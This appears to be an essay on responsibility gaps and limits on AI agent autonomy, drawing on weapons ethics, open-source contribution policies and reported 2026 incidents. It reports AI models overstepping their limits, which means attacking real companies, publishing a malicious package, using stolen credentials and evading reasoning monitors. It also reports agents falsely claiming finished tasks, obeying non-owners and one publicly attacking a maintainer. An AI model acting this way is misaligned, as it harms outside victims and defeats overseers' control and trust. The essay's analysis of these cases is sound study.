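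Mitchell and colleagues also point to a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit in full autonomy and prefer systems that leave people some control.

This argument would hold even if someone had agreed to answer for everything an agent did. But Mitchell and colleagues list risks without measuring them. To show that a limit makes people safer, they would need to compare the harm agents do with the harm people do in the same jobs. Agents now routinely write and run code, usually inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep them away from other systems. Safety therefore depends mostly on whether the "predefined constraints" hold.

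### When the constraints failed

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organizations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to find a piece of secret information on a test network. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the tests.

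Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, and got into a database containing several hundred rows. In all four of its runs, the model's written reasoning identified the company as real, but the attack continued. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public source of Python software. It was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. The model then used credentials stolen from a security company to get further into that company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the target was real. In September, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January.

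A responsibility gap is hard to find here, at least for answerability. Anthropic contacted the victims, published its findings and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". It also admitted that it and Irregular could have checked the connections before the tests and monitored them in real time. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defense. Such checks and monitoring are fairly ordinary precautions, so there is a good case that the companies were also at fault.

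Anthropic's first explanation was partly wrong, however. In July it said that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers intend. In September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. Mythos 5 had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation. But when researchers restarted it partway through the task and made it clearer that the systems were real, its behavior hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning, so, like the manager who bought the invoice agent, it could explain its own decisions better than the model's.

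The control gap is much clearer. Each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and nobody intervened. The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by July had not noticed the attacks. Anthropic was answerable for its models the whole time, but this didn't protect the victims.

Anthropic has since tightened its tests. By default, hacking tests should now run without internet access, and prompts should state what the model may and may not do. An automated monitor blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Nobody has to approve each action. Anthropic believes that proper isolation of the environments, which is a limit on permissions rather than an approval rule, would have prevented all four incidents.

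Anthropic also tested monitors that check a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. These monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

### Dangerous agents with little initiative

In *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make AI agents fail. The agents had email accounts, file storage and an unrestricted ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. They obeyed people who weren't their owners, disclosed sensitive information and sometimes reported finishing tasks they hadn't finished. One agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it disabled its email program to protect a secret, but it didn't properly check that the secret was gone. The agents also refused some harmful requests, such as one to help fake the sender of an email.

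Yet the agents showed little initiative. People prompted most of their actions, and the agents tended to ask for detailed instructions even when their owners wanted them to work independently. The study places them at level 2 on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. They could carry out well-defined tasks but could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. A level 3 agent can recognize this and hand control to a person.

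On this scale, the more autonomous agent may be the safer one, which would count against the claim that risk rises with autonomy. The agents in the study were dangerous because they combined broad permissions with poor judgment. The study recommends restricting autonomy in unguarded deployments, but its evidence most directly supports restricting permissions. Because the researchers were looking for failures, the study doesn't show how often they would happen in ordinary use, or whether preventing them would justify making the agents less useful.

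### Respect for persons

Some people would oppose certain autonomous machines even if they were safe. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow accepts that autonomous weapons might be better than people at telling legitimate targets from illegitimate ones in some settings, such as attacks on ships, tanks or aircraft in a limited area. He acknowledges that his argument about responsibility is controversial, and suspects that it assumes a fuller kind of autonomy than some planned weapons will have. He still objects to autonomous weapons because he thinks using them fails to respect the people they kill.

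Sparrow draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that people must treat one another as persons even in war. A soldier who considers whether a man is a combatant acknowledges that he might have a right not to be targeted. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, Sparrow says, there is a sense in which nobody decides whether that person should live or die.

Sparrow recognizes a difficulty with this argument. If the weapon is merely a tool, the officer who launches it makes the decision, and she may know as much about her victims as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates. He therefore appeals to convention, arguing that what counts as respectful depends partly on what people think is respectful, as with the treatment of corpses. He cites a survey that found strong hostility to letting robots kill people, and concludes that a treaty should ban such weapons.

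Jenkins and Purves (2016) replied that using autonomous weapons is not really any less respectful than using accepted ones. They also argued that if an army may send soldiers, sending autonomous weapons instead is consistent with respect when it would kill fewer civilians.

Sparrow had already questioned whether fewer deaths would settle the matter. A soldier who deliberately or negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse herself by saying that others kill three. That is true, but it doesn't show that a careful army must choose the option it expects to kill more civilians.

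In his rejoinder, *Robots as “Evil Means”?* (2016), Sparrow explains why it is hard to show that a weapon's effects make it evil in itself. Even anti-personnel mines can be confined to defensive use in marked areas that civilians cannot enter. Whether a weapon counts as evil in itself therefore depends largely on convention. Conventions can create real duties, since mutilating a corpse is wrong even though the corpse feels nothing. But if people came to regard autonomous weapons as they now regard long-range missiles, the objection that autonomous weapons are evil in themselves would lose much of its force, even if the weapons stayed the same.

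Outside war, respect might be at stake if a machine dismissed an employee, who could feel insulted even if the decision was correct. A limit based on respect would depend on the kind of decision, and the objection would remain even if the machine made few errors or someone volunteered to answer for it.

### The reasons behind existing limits

Open-source software projects, which let outsiders contribute code, give responsibility as a reason for some of their rules. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) compared the policies of six organizations. Only matplotlib, which makes charting software, and LLVM, which makes tools for building programs, explicitly dealt with agents that contribute without a person's approval, and both banned them.

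In February 2026, an agent called crabby-rathbun submitted code to matplotlib. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the project, rejected it under the ban, and the agent published a blog post attacking him by name. The agent also submitted code to SymPy, a mathematics project whose policy covered only people using AI tools. Someone complained on SymPy's mailing list that in such cases "no human will be held accountable".

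The concern here is more about answerability than blame. LLVM requires contributors to be able to answer reviewers' questions about their work. This comes close to the result described in the closure premise, because reviewers can reject code that nobody can explain. The invoice clerk, by contrast, can't hold up 1,000 payments a day until she understands each one.

LLVM also cited the growing number of nuisance contributions. AI makes code easy to produce, but reviewing it still takes effort. A project concerned only with answerability could let agents contribute whenever their owners agreed to answer for them, but reviewers might still have too much to read. And matplotlib's ban could not prevent the blog post, which the agent published elsewhere.

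Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) addresses both safety and responsibility. It advises organizations to limit an agent's autonomy and tool access to contain risks, and to set checkpoints for human approval so that people remain meaningfully accountable.

THE Journal reported in September 2026 that Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its models ranks human control above autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. The Next Web reported in October that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wants companies to treat advanced models like powerful insiders who might make mistakes or be compromised. That risk is a safety reason for being able to stop a model, whoever is responsible for it.

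Participants in the United Nations debate on autonomous weapons have appealed to safety and dignity as well as to the accountability gap. In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross recommended banning unpredictable autonomous weapons, notably because of their indiscriminate effects. It also recommended banning the use of autonomous weapons against people, partly on the ethical ground of protecting humanity.

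These reasons could lead to different treaties. A treaty meant to preserve accountability might allow any weapon that a commander could properly answer for. One meant to protect civilians might allow any weapon that was accurate enough. One meant to protect dignity might ban the use of even accurate weapons to target people, but allow a ship's defenses to shoot down missiles by themselves.

### Does having to answer make people careful?

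The strongest argument in defense of responsibility is that it makes people safer. People take more care when they expect to have to explain themselves, so a limit on autonomy that keeps someone answerable may also prevent harm. In the experiments on delegation, people cheated more when they could give a machine a vague goal. This suggests that delegation can weaken restraint, but the experiments didn't test whether having to answer for the outcome would restore it.

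Veluwenkamp and Hindriks argue, much as Königs does, that companies can't escape blame by using autonomous machines, since anyone who sets up a machine to avoid blame is indirectly to blame for what it does. But the prospect of blame deters people only if someone is likely to find out and demand an answer.

The 2026 incidents give the reply some support, because one company's public account led another to uncover harm. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In response, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found attacks that the victims it was able to contact had not noticed. But Anthropic could expect to have to answer for its models even before July, and it still relied largely on one layer of defense.

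If answerability matters because it makes people careful, its value depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose the firm made a director answerable for the invoice agent, and she improved its checks so that it paid 2 forgeries in an average year instead of 2.5. Her appointment would save the firm $20,000 a year. If a rule requiring human approval had the same effect, it would also save $20,000 a year, before the approvers' wages. Anyone who counts the responsibility gap as a further harm needs a separate reason to think it bad.

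Responsibility and safety are hardest to separate before anything has gone wrong. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) want human control both to avoid unreasonable risks and to ensure that someone remains responsible. Control also depends on people knowing which risks they are supposed to prevent. In Anthropic's tests, a misunderstanding between two companies left the internet connection open, and neither checked carefully enough to discover it. The companies may have lacked control partly because their duties were unclear.

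If so, the remedy was to make someone responsible for the connection. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the setup before every hacking test. Someone who had checked the setup in January could have closed the connection and still let the model attack anything inside the sandbox without asking for approval.
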